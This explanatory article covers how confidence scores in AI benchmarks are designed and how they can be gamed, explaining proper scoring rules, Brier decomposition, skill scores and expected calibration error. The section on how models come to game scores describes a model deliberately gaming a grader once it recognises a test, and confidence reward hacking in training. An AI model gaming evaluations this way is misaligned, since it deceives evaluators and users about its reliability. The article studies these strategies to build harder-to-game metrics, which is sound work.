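# Anti-gaming penalties in AI evaluation: scoring confidence so that models cannot win by degenerate strategies

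## Confidence scores and what counts as gaming them

Anti-gaming penalties are deductions in an AI test's scoring that stop a model from raising its score by giving uninformative responses. They are used mostly in tests of confidence. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, scored by how many a language model (the kind of system that generates text for chatbots) gets right. Some benchmarks also have the model state how sure it is of each answer, as a number, and compare that number with whether the answer was correct. This comparison is useful, but a model can distort it by giving the same well-chosen number for every answer, which can make its confidence look accurate.

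### Asking for a number

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) tests language models on 2,500 questions written by subject experts, on topics from mathematics to classics. Each model is prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then extracts the final answer and the confidence, and marks the answer right or wrong against the key. If the response includes no confidence, o3-mini is instructed to enter 100, so a model that only fails to follow the format is recorded as certain.

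Simpler graders also make mistakes. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), a set of five small tests of how models handle confidence, grades answers with a text-matching program. One model correctly named the three winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics with a confidence of 100, but the program marked it wrong because the model included a middle initial that wasn't in the answer key. An error like this lowers the model's accuracy score and also makes the model look overconfident.

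*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a stated percentage with two other ways of measuring confidence. One has the model choose from words running from "very low" to "very high". The other asks the model whether an answer is correct and reads the probability it gives to the word "true". This second method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which most commercial providers do not offer. The wording of the request can also affect the stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varies the request, from a probability between 0% and 100% to a confidence between 0 and 10, and finds that larger models give more consistent numbers across the variants.

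Phan and colleagues' first results give one reason to score confidence as well as accuracy. Eight leading models of early 2025 answered between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions correctly, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 points (roughly, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy). The low accuracy was partly by design, since the organisers had removed questions that existing models could answer, but nothing in the design required the models to be so confident.

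Models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in calibration error. On the August 2025 leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), published by the company that co-organised the benchmark, three models shared second place. Two of them had accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3% but calibration errors of 72 and 34. The leaderboard ranks by accuracy, so this difference did not affect their places. A more accurate model can also have a higher calibration error. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale AI's figures for February 2026, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 45.9% accuracy and an error of 50, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46. To show why users should care, Oliveira describes a company that sends every answer with confidence below 80 to a human reviewer. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence, which accuracy does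 not measure.

### Calibration and resolution

Confidence scores can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Resolution is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose Ada and Ben take the same ten-question quiz, give the same answers, and each get six right.

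| Questions | Result | Ada's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 20% |
| 7–10 | wrong | 60% | 20% |

Ada gave ten answers at 60% confidence and got six right, so her calibration is perfect. Ben's is also perfect, because he got all five of his 100% answers right and one in five of his 20% answers. But only Ben's numbers would help someone decide which answers to check. Ada's have no resolution because they are the same for every answer.

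A score that measures only calibration cannot distinguish Ada from Ben. Scale AI describes a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is similar to its accuracy, such as 50% confidence with 50% accuracy, and Ada meets that description exactly. Other scores, including the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome), rank Ben higher.

### Degenerate strategies

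A degenerate strategy is a way of answering that ignores the content of the question, or discards what the model knows about it, and still scores well. A simple test is whether the score would stay high if someone shuffled which answer went with which question.

What an evaluator shuffles depends on which part of the response might be gamed. To test confidence, the evaluator keeps the answers and their marks in place and randomly reassigns the confidence numbers. Ada's score does not change, since she gives 60% every time. Ben's gets much worse. After a shuffle, his 100% answers are right only 60% of the time on average, and so are his 20% answers, so both groups are off by 40 points. To test strategies that involve the answer itself, the evaluator shuffles whole responses across questions, because a response like "I don't know" fits every question equally well.

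The main strategies are these:

- Constant high confidence: the model answers normally but reports 100, or nearly 100, every time, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on one of Oliveira's tests.
- Constant confidence at the average accuracy: the model reports the share of questions it expects to get right, which is Ada's method.
- Always guessing: where a wrong answer costs no more than a blank, a model that bluffs will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out.
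- Always abstaining: a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, so a score that counts only errors rates it perfect.
- Wrong answers with zero confidence: Kalai and colleagues note that a model could be wrong on every question of Humanity's Last Exam, report 0% each time, and have a calibration error of zero.
- Arbitrary variation: the model scatters its confidence over, say, 70, 85 and 95 with no regard to the question, so that it appears to discriminate.

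The last of these remains after the shuffle whenever the score rewards variety itself, because reordering numbers does not change their spread.

Always guessing is the most ordinary of these strategies. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Only one of the ten influential evaluations they reviewed gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Guessing is sensible under such rules, and it need not discard any of the model's information about other questions. But it hides from the reader that the model had no answer to this one.

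A model can report its confidence correctly and still get the same score when those reports are shuffled among the questions. A forecaster who calls ten fair coin tosses should say 50% each time, and shuffling those reports changes nothing because no toss is easier to predict than another. Reporting the same confidence every time becomes degenerate when the questions differ in difficulty for the model and its reports don't reflect this.

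The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### How models come to behave this way

In the case of confidence scores the pressure can come from several directions, and they leave much the same trace in the data.

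A model can game a confidence score deliberately, as the word "gaming" suggests. It recognises that it is being tested, works out how the grader scores it, and reports the confidence that would score highest. Its answers alone could hardly show that it did this. Better evidence would be written reasoning in which the model weighs the scoring rule, or confidence that changes when the prompt describes a different rule but asks the same questions.

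A model trained on a confidence metric can learn to game it without planning to. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on both correctness and stated confidence. A badly designed reward can favor giving a wrong answer with low confidence over trying to answer correctly, because the low confidence then counts as accurate self-knowledge. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

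Developers can produce the same result by selection. If a company trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best calibration figure, any quirk that artificially improves the figure is more likely to reach the public, even though no version was trained on it. There is little evidence that this happens with confidence scores. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) describes developers as optimising their models for leaderboard performance, but the scores it cites are accuracies. On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, such as Scale AI's, a developer cannot raise a model's rank by improving its calibration figure, honestly or otherwise.

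The evidence for habit is much better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or not.

### Dai's study of confidence scales

*Rescaling Confidence* (Dai, 2026) tested for the same tendency in six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems from GSM8K; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The prompt told them to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

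On average, each model used only 15 to 28 of the scale's 101 values. For each model, three round values made up more than 78% of all reports, averaged over the datasets, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro they made up 92%. Gemini gave 100 most often, in 68% of its reports. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and Meta's two Llama 4 models gave 90 most often.

Dai then changed only the scale in the prompt. The table gives what Dai calls metacognitive efficiency, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, given how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means the confidence reports lose none of the available information.

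| Model | 0–100 | 0–20 | 60–100 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

A scale from 0 to 20 helped all six models, and Dai recommends it as an alternative to the usual 0–100. A 0–5 scale gave worse results than 0–100 for every model. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 hurt badly. The models bunched their reports closer to the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3.1% of it. Some of the measured loss may come from the arithmetic, because Dai converts every scale to run from 0 to 1 and, in one version of the measure,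 counts anything above 0.9 as high confidence. If a model habitually reports 95, that converts to 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so it counts as high confidence only on the first.

The unusual ranges provide the best evidence that the reports reflect habit. About one number in five between 0 and 73 is a multiple of five, yet multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of the reports on that scale. On the 3–38 scale the share was still 58% to 68%, and up to 21% of a model's reports fell well outside the permitted range. A model choosing numbers to improve its score would have little reason to prefer 70 to 68, and no reason to give a number that the instructions rule out.

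Dai also examined the probabilities that two models with downloadable weights assign just before they write the number. On the 0–100 scale, more than 92% of the probability among the leading candidates fell on multiples of five. Dai attributes this to how common round numbers are in training text. That is plausible, but the study measures only the models' outputs, not their training data.

It is less clear how much information these bunched scores carry. Dai reports that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 74% to 88% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would be 50%. The 79% reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot be right if the paper's other figures are. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on about two-thirds of its answers, and 79% of those were correct, compared with 78% of its answers overall. Because those rates are so close, the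 figure could not be much above 65% even if Gemini's scores ranked the remaining third perfectly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* calls stated confidence systematically uninformative. The bunching is well supported, but it is less certain that the bunched scores still rank answers usefully.

A model's habit of favoring certain confidence values can also affect its training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can use only the confidence values a model produces. A model that almost never reports 40 gets few chances to learn when 40 would be right.

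### Penalising the pattern

A scoring program receives only answers and confidence scores, so it cannot tell why a model reports 95 on every question. The model might do so by calculation, through training, from habit, or because its developer picked that number for the score it earns. Users face the same problem whatever the reason. Oliveira's tests explicitly score only a model's output, not its internal state. An evaluator who deducts points for flat confidence therefore has to show that the pattern carries no information on questions where it should, but does not have to show intent. The deduction also falls on an honest forecaster who is equally unsure of everything, so the choice of questions matters as much as the size of the penalty.

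## Proper scoring rules and their limits

Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster might start "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts that removes this temptation, and researchers who test language models still choose it for that reason. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test of models' confidence, uses the Brier score because a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief.

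### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the actual outcome into points, which can be rewards or losses. The examples below use losses, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The expected score is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities.

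Some natural-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the loss is the distance between the report and the outcome, so that a report of 70% loses 0.3 if the answer is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but would expect to lose only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that under this linear score a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting 0% or 100%, unless their belief is exactly 50%, in which case every report does equally well.

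The Brier score squares the distance, and this is enough to fix the problem. Let p be the probability that the answer is right and r the reported confidence. With probability p the loss is (1 − r)², and otherwise it is r². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only r, which appears only in (r − p)². That term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. In the example above, the forecaster expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

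The logarithmic score, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, has a loss of −ln(r) for a right answer and −ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. The expected loss is −p ln(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope as r changes is −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is negative when r is below p, zero at p and positive above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest at r = p, so this score is strictly proper too.

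There are infinitely many other proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the first general description of them to McCarthy in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of the form that Leonard Savage published in 1971. In this form, each rule comes from a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upward throughout. When a forecaster reports r, the reward is set by the straight line that touches the curve at r. The line's height at probability 1 is the reward for a right answer, and its height at probability 0 is the reward for a wrong one. A forecaster who believes p expects a reward equal to the line's height at p. Since each line lies below the curve except where it touches, the forecaster does best by reporting p. The parabola r² − r produces the Brier score with its sign reversed.

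A proper scoring rule gives a model a reason to report its confidence honestly, but not necessarily to choose a correct answer. The term p(1 − p) is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model can avoid a penalty by giving such an answer and reporting zero confidence. Tan and colleagues therefore class the plain Brier and logarithmic scores as hackable when developers use them alone as training rewards.

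### The cost of one confident error

The two scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. It is 4.6 at 99% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%. The table shows the average loss for a model that gets 11 of 12 questions right and gives the same confidence every time.

| Confidence on every answer | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
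|---|---|---|
| 91.7% | 0.076 | 0.287 |
| 99% | 0.082 | 0.393 |
| 99.9% | 0.083 | 0.577 |
| 100% | 0.083 | infinite |

The logarithmic score strongly deters models from reporting 100% out of habit, but the Brier score does so only weakly. Moving from the best constant report to 100% raises this model's Brier loss by only 0.007.

But under the log score, a single infinite loss makes a model's whole average infinite, however good its other answers are, and the loss may not be the model's fault. The grading error over a middle initial in Oliveira's tests would have caused one, because the model had reported 100% confidence. A wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam that left out the confidence would also cause one, because the grader enters 100 when the confidence is missing. An evaluator can limit the damage by treating every report above 99% as 99%, but then 99% and 99.99% confidence get the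 same score. The Brier score is safer for tests with automatic grading and models that often report 100% confidence.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score combines calibration and resolution in a single number, and that an evaluator can separate them again. First, group the answers by stated confidence. For each group k, let wₖ be its share of all the answers, rₖ the stated confidence and aₖ the fraction that were right. Let A be the overall accuracy. Then

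Brier score = Σ wₖ(rₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − A)² + A(1 − A).

The first sum, which Murphy called reliability, is the penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better despite the name. The second is resolution, which counts in the model's favor. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how many answers were right.

The formula follows from the algebra already given. Within a group, the average loss is (rₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ), with the group's accuracy aₖ in place of p. For the remaining step, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that the average of aₖ(1 − aₖ) over the groups equals A(1 − A) minus the resolution, which is the variance of the group accuracies.

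In Ada and Ben's ten-question quiz, all Ada's answers fall in one group, whose accuracy matches her stated confidence of 60%. Her reliability and resolution are therefore both zero, and her loss equals the uncertainty term, 0.24. Ben's reliability is also zero, but his two groups have accuracies of 100% and 20%, each 40 percentage points from the average. His resolution is therefore 0.16, and his loss is 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08.

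Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive version, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy of its group and scores the answers again. Reliability is the resulting drop in loss. Resolution is how much the corrected reports beat a constant report of the overall accuracy. Ada's corrected reports all equal the overall accuracy, so her resolution is zero.

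Ada's result also shows that a low Brier score is not the same as good calibration, since she is perfectly calibrated but her loss is three times Ben's. *ConfidenceBench* nevertheless describes lower scores as better calibration. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, do not count squared error as a calibration measure because it can stay well above zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, no matter how many questions there are. However, a forecaster can lower the usual calibration measures by reporting the same confidence on every question. Reporting the parts of the score separately helps, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does this for language models' ratings of their own confidence, ability and effort.

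The separate terms of the Brier score can mislead when there are few questions. Suppose a model gets 11 of 12 questions right and assigns three confidence values at random, each to four answers. The group containing the wrong answer has 75% accuracy and the other two have 100%. Resolution is then 0.014, or 18% of the model's maximum, although the confidence values carry no information. If the model uses twelve different values, every group contains one answer and resolution reaches its maximum, so an evaluator who rewarded resolution alone would reward arbitrary variation. The full Brier score is harder to game this way because random scatter also raises the reliability term, on average by more than it raises resolution.

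### How little a constant report costs

Brier had already worked out the best constant report. In his example of ten forecasts it rained three times, so a forecaster who could not tell one day from another would do best by saying 30% every day. That earns a loss of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for saying 20% every day and 0.095 for the actual forecasts. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he also scored the probability of no rain.)

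If a model rating its own answers reports the same confidence every time, the best value to report is its average accuracy, A. The resulting loss is A(1 − A), which shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%.

| Accuracy | Loss if confidence always equals accuracy | Loss if confidence is always 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 91.7% (11 of 12) | 0.076 | 0.083 |
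| 98% | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If the model with 11 of 12 answers right reports a confidence of 0.917 every time, its loss is 0.917 × 0.083 = 0.076, which is 92.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect. A model with the same answers that reported 1 for every right answer and 0 for the wrong one would score 100. Showing the user exactly which answer to check therefore adds only 7.6 points.

This is the best reason for wanting more than a proper score. In Oliveira's version, a model that reports nearly 100 on every item gets a moderate Brier score but gives the user no information about its calibration, so the test adds penalties for flat confidence. Noise can also easily hide the gap in a short test. If the constant model had got one more question wrong, its loss would have risen by 0.069, almost as much as perfect discrimination would have lowered it.

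Differences in accuracy can also outweigh the gap. The constant model's confidence is useless for choosing between answers, but its loss of 0.076 ranks it above Ben, whose confidence is very informative and whose loss is 0.08. *ConfidenceBench* reports a baseline loss of 0.1875 for a model that guesses among four options and gives 25% confidence each time. A model that is right 75% of the time and always gives 75% confidence has the same loss.

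A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones still expects a better Brier score if it reports higher confidence in the right ones. The gain is small because the questions are easy for the model. On questions it gets right half the time, perfect discrimination would improve its score by 25 points. Choosing harder questions therefore increases the gain without changing the scoring rule. Deducting points for low spread in confidence also increases it, but makes the rule improper.

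Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score gives every constant report the same poor result, at least among scores that average the losses from separate questions. Their proof uses calculus, but an example shows why. If a forecaster knows only that 90% of the answers are right, a strictly proper score has to make 90% the best report, so always saying 90% must score better than always saying 50%, even though both are constant. Jolliffe and Stephenson recommend keeping propriety and comparing a forecaster with the best uninformative strategy, which for the Brier score is to always report the overall share of right answers.

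### Skill scores

Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same set of events. Confidence tests usually break this condition even when every model gets the same questions, because each model is predicting whether its own answers are right. The usual remedy in meteorology is a skill score, which rescales the result by a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

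This seems to answer the designers' complaint if the baseline is a constant report at the model's own accuracy. The model with 11 of 12 right and constant confidence scores zero, and Ben scores 1 − 0.08/0.24 = 0.67.

Dividing by the baseline's score can make a skill score improper if the baseline comes from the same answers that are being scored. The divisor then depends on how those answers turn out, which a forecaster can exploit. If the evaluator instead fixes the baseline's score beforehand, from other data, the division only changes the units and the skill score is still proper.

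Suppose a contestant has answered ten questions and knows that eight answers are right and one is wrong. She gives the tenth a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, her accuracy will be 90% and the baseline's loss 0.09. If it is wrong, her accuracy will be 80% and the baseline's loss 0.16. Her skill score depends on her own loss divided by the baseline's, so the same loss lowers her score more when the tenth answer is right. She therefore maximizes her expected skill by reporting 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09), or 64%, which is 14 points higher than she believes. This raises her expected skill from 0.783 to 0.800.

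In a 1973 paper separate from the one on the decomposition, Murphy found that skill scores are improper whether the evaluator rescales each forecast individually or the whole collection at once. Individual rescaling can encourage a lot of hedging, meaning reports that differ from the forecaster's beliefs. Collective rescaling usually encourages only a little, and it is close to strictly proper with 100 forecasts or more. In the quiz example, hedging also shrinks with more answers. The contestant's best report falls from 64% to 52% when there are 100 answers, of which 89 are certainly right, ten certainly wrong and one uncertain.

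A skill score is a reasonable choice for a benchmark with thousands of questions but a poor one for a test with a dozen. Even on a large benchmark, a model with high accuracy could raise its skill score by getting some easy questions wrong on purpose and reporting 0% confidence in those answers, because the baseline is easiest to beat when accuracy is near 50%.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents forecast events that people also bet on, subtracts the baseline instead of dividing by it. In its example, an agent gives 80% to an event that the market prices at 60%, and the event happens. The agent's loss is 0.04 and the market's is 0.16, so the agent scores +0.12. The agent's report doesn't affect the market's loss, so subtracting doesn't change which report is best for the agent. This works because the agent and the market are forecasting the same event, but a model rating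 its own answers has no market price to subtract.

### When only first place counts

Proper scoring rules encourage honest reports on the assumption that forecasters want the best expected score. In a contest with one prize, forecasters want to finish first, and reporting something other than their true beliefs can improve their chances.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters predict one event and the better score wins. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and expects her rival to report 90%. If she also reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 91% instead would let her win whenever the event happens, raising her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate, while her expected Brier loss would rise only from 0.160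 to 0.172.

Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then looked for the submission most likely to win a prize. An AI leaderboard that ranked models by Brier score could give developers a similar reason to adjust the confidence their models report.

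*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that honest reporting is not always the best way to win a forecasting competition, even over many questions, where luck should average out. In the main example, one forecaster knows the exact probability of each event, and the others know nothing and say 50%. The expert is already far ahead and can lose only through bad luck, so she gains by moving her reports toward everyone else's, which makes her score less variable. If the true probabilities are all 90% or 10%, then with 32 or more events she does better by reporting 70% and 30% than by staying close to the truth, provided her rivals report roughly what they believe. Trailing forecasters need good luck to win, so they have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants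 will be nearly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honesty strictly best in every case. A forecaster has infinitely many possible reports but a fixed rule has only a few possible winners, so some changes to a report make no difference to who wins. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters, each starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organizer adjusts it by how well that forecaster did:

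chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The score here is a reward between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier loss. Because a forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with a proper score, she again does best by reporting honestly. In the two-person example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and 49.9% if she reports 91%. The organizer has to subtract the others' scores rather than divide by the total, because dividing would bring back the fault in skill scores. The logarithmic score can't be used here because an infinite loss would make a forecaster's probability of winning negative.

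When a lottery decides the prize, a clearly better forecaster can still have little more than an even chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues address this by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches certainty as the number of independent events grows, but slowly. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) cite a result that the lottery method needs on the order of n log n events to find the best of n forecasters, while an ordinary contest among honest forecasters needs only about log n. They know of no significant competition that has used the lottery method, which they attribute partly to organizers' dislike of picking winners at random.

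WOMAC, Srinivasan and colleagues' own method, scores each contestant against a combination of the other contestants' predictions. The organizer weights the predictions after seeing the outcomes, on the theory that the combination is closer to the true probability than the yes-or-no outcome is. On real forecasting data, WOMAC predicted contestants' later performance better than the ordinary method did. But it has no lottery, and Srinivasan and colleagues say its incentives are hard to analyze directly, so it lacks the lottery's guarantee of honesty. It also needs many contestants forecasting the same events. That suits a forecasting tournament, but in a confidence test each model estimates whether its own answer is right, which is little evidence of whether another model's answer is.

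## Calibration error and why a constant report can lower it

Tests of language models' confidence often report a calibration error alongside or instead of the Brier score, usually the expected calibration error (ECE). *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) describes ECE as by far the most common measure of calibration in machine learning. It is easier to interpret than a Brier score, because an ECE of 0.12 means that a model's confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. But ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a model can often lower it by giving every answer the same confidence.

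### Calculating ECE

A single answer is either right or wrong, so an evaluator can compare confidence with accuracy only across a group of answers. To calculate ECE, the evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example ten bins that each cover 10 percentage points. For each bin k, let wₖ be its share of all the answers, cₖ the average confidence and aₖ the fraction that were right. Then

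ECE = Σ wₖ|aₖ − cₖ|.

The vertical bars make every gap positive, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its reports fall into three of the ten bins.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 65% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 | 4.5 |
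| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 84% | 12 | 6.0 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 12.5 points, or 0.125. If the model replaced all its reports with their average, 81.5%, every answer would be in the same bin. The model got 73 answers right, so its ECE would fall to 8.5 points. It would fall because the model was underconfident in the 50–60% bin, and combining the bins lets that underconfidence offset some of the overconfidence elsewhere. If the model reported 73% every time, its ECE would be zero, like Ada's in the ten-question quiz.

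Hartline and colleagues prove that this kind of pooling never raises ECE, because the gap in the pooled bin is the signed sum of the separate gaps, and the size of that sum can't exceed the total of their sizes. The result holds on every test, whatever the outcomes, and not only on average. It also holds for several smoother measures proposed as replacements for ECE.

### An honest forecaster with a worse ECE

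The model's original reports in the table were wrong, but a constant report can also have a lower calibration error than the reports of a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every outcome. *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with n questions, where the probabilities of a right answer are 1/n, 2/n, and so on up to 1. An honest forecaster reports these probabilities, and a lazy one reports 50% every time.

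Suppose there are 1,000 questions and ten equal bins, and the honest forecaster's reports put 100 questions in each bin. In the bin from 40% to 50%, about 45 answers should be right, but luck moves the actual number up or down by about four on average. The bin therefore shows a gap of about 4 points even though every report in it was correct. Gaps are smaller in the bins near 0% and 100%, where luck matters less, and the average over all ten bins is 3.2 points. The lazy forecaster has a single bin of 1,000 questions, where luck mostly cancels out, so the expected gap is only 1.0 point.

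More bins make the comparison worse for the honest forecaster, because each bin then holds fewer questions and is more exposed to luck.

| Number of bins | Expected ECE, honest reports | Expected ECE, always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.010 |

The Brier score ranks the two correctly, with an expected loss of 0.167 for the honest forecaster and 0.25 for the lazy one. Under ECE with ten bins, the lazy forecaster could get the average wrong and still win, because always saying 52% gives an expected ECE of about 0.02.

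A longer test doesn't remove the lazy forecaster's advantage. Lu and colleagues show that with m bins and n questions, ECE is on the order of √(m/n) for the honest forecaster and √(1/n) for the lazy one. Both shrink as n grows, but their ratio stays the same. On a test of 100 questions with ten bins, the expected values are about 0.10 and 0.03, so an honest model could easily look 7 points worse than a lazy one.

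These numbers are small compared with the calibration errors of 73 to 89 points that early-2025 models had on Humanity's Last Exam, almost none of which were due to luck. The problem matters most for models that are already close to calibrated, and on short tests.

A model also has to know its average accuracy to choose a good constant, which is hard on an unfamiliar test. On an easy test, 100% is close enough. Scale AI tested four OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and all four got 96% to 97% right. o1 and o3-mini reported 100% confidence on nearly every answer and had calibration errors of 4 points. o3 varied its confidence, averaged 84%, and had an error of 24 points. (Plain ECE couldn't exceed about 19 points with those averages, so Scale AI's measure probably gives extra weight to large gaps.) Scale AI's researchers could see no obvious pattern in when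 o3 gave low confidence, so these results don't show that its higher error was unfair. But the low error of o1 and o3-mini is no evidence that they can recognise their own mistakes.

### Truthful calibration measures

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) proposed calling a calibration measure truthful if no false report has a lower expected error than the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. Proper scoring rules meet the same requirement, but here it applies to a measure that scores all the answers together. They studied forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast, and found that all the existing calibration measures they examined were far from truthful. Their own measure is approximately truthful, meaning that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable one.

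The Brier score is truthful, but it isn't a calibration measure. A calibration measure has to approach zero on long tests when the forecaster is calibrated and stay above zero when the forecaster isn't.

Hartline and colleagues explain why meeting both demands at once seemed hard. Suppose the outcomes of a test alternate between wrong and right. The table compares three forecasters, each alternating between the two reports shown.

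| Report before a wrong answer | Report before a right answer | ECE | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The Brier loss falls steadily as the reports move toward the outcomes, but ECE rises and then falls. A developer who watched only ECE would think a model was getting worse as it began to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. However, truthfulness requires only that the true probabilities give the lowest error on average over the possible outcomes, so the error need not fall at every step for one particular set of outcomes.

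Hartline and colleagues found the first measures that are exactly truthful, for tests where each outcome is yes or no and the forecaster submits every report before seeing any outcome. Their main construction is a squared binned error. Let rᵢ be the report on question i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

squared binned error = (1/n²) Σₖ (Σᵢ (rᵢ − yᵢ))²,

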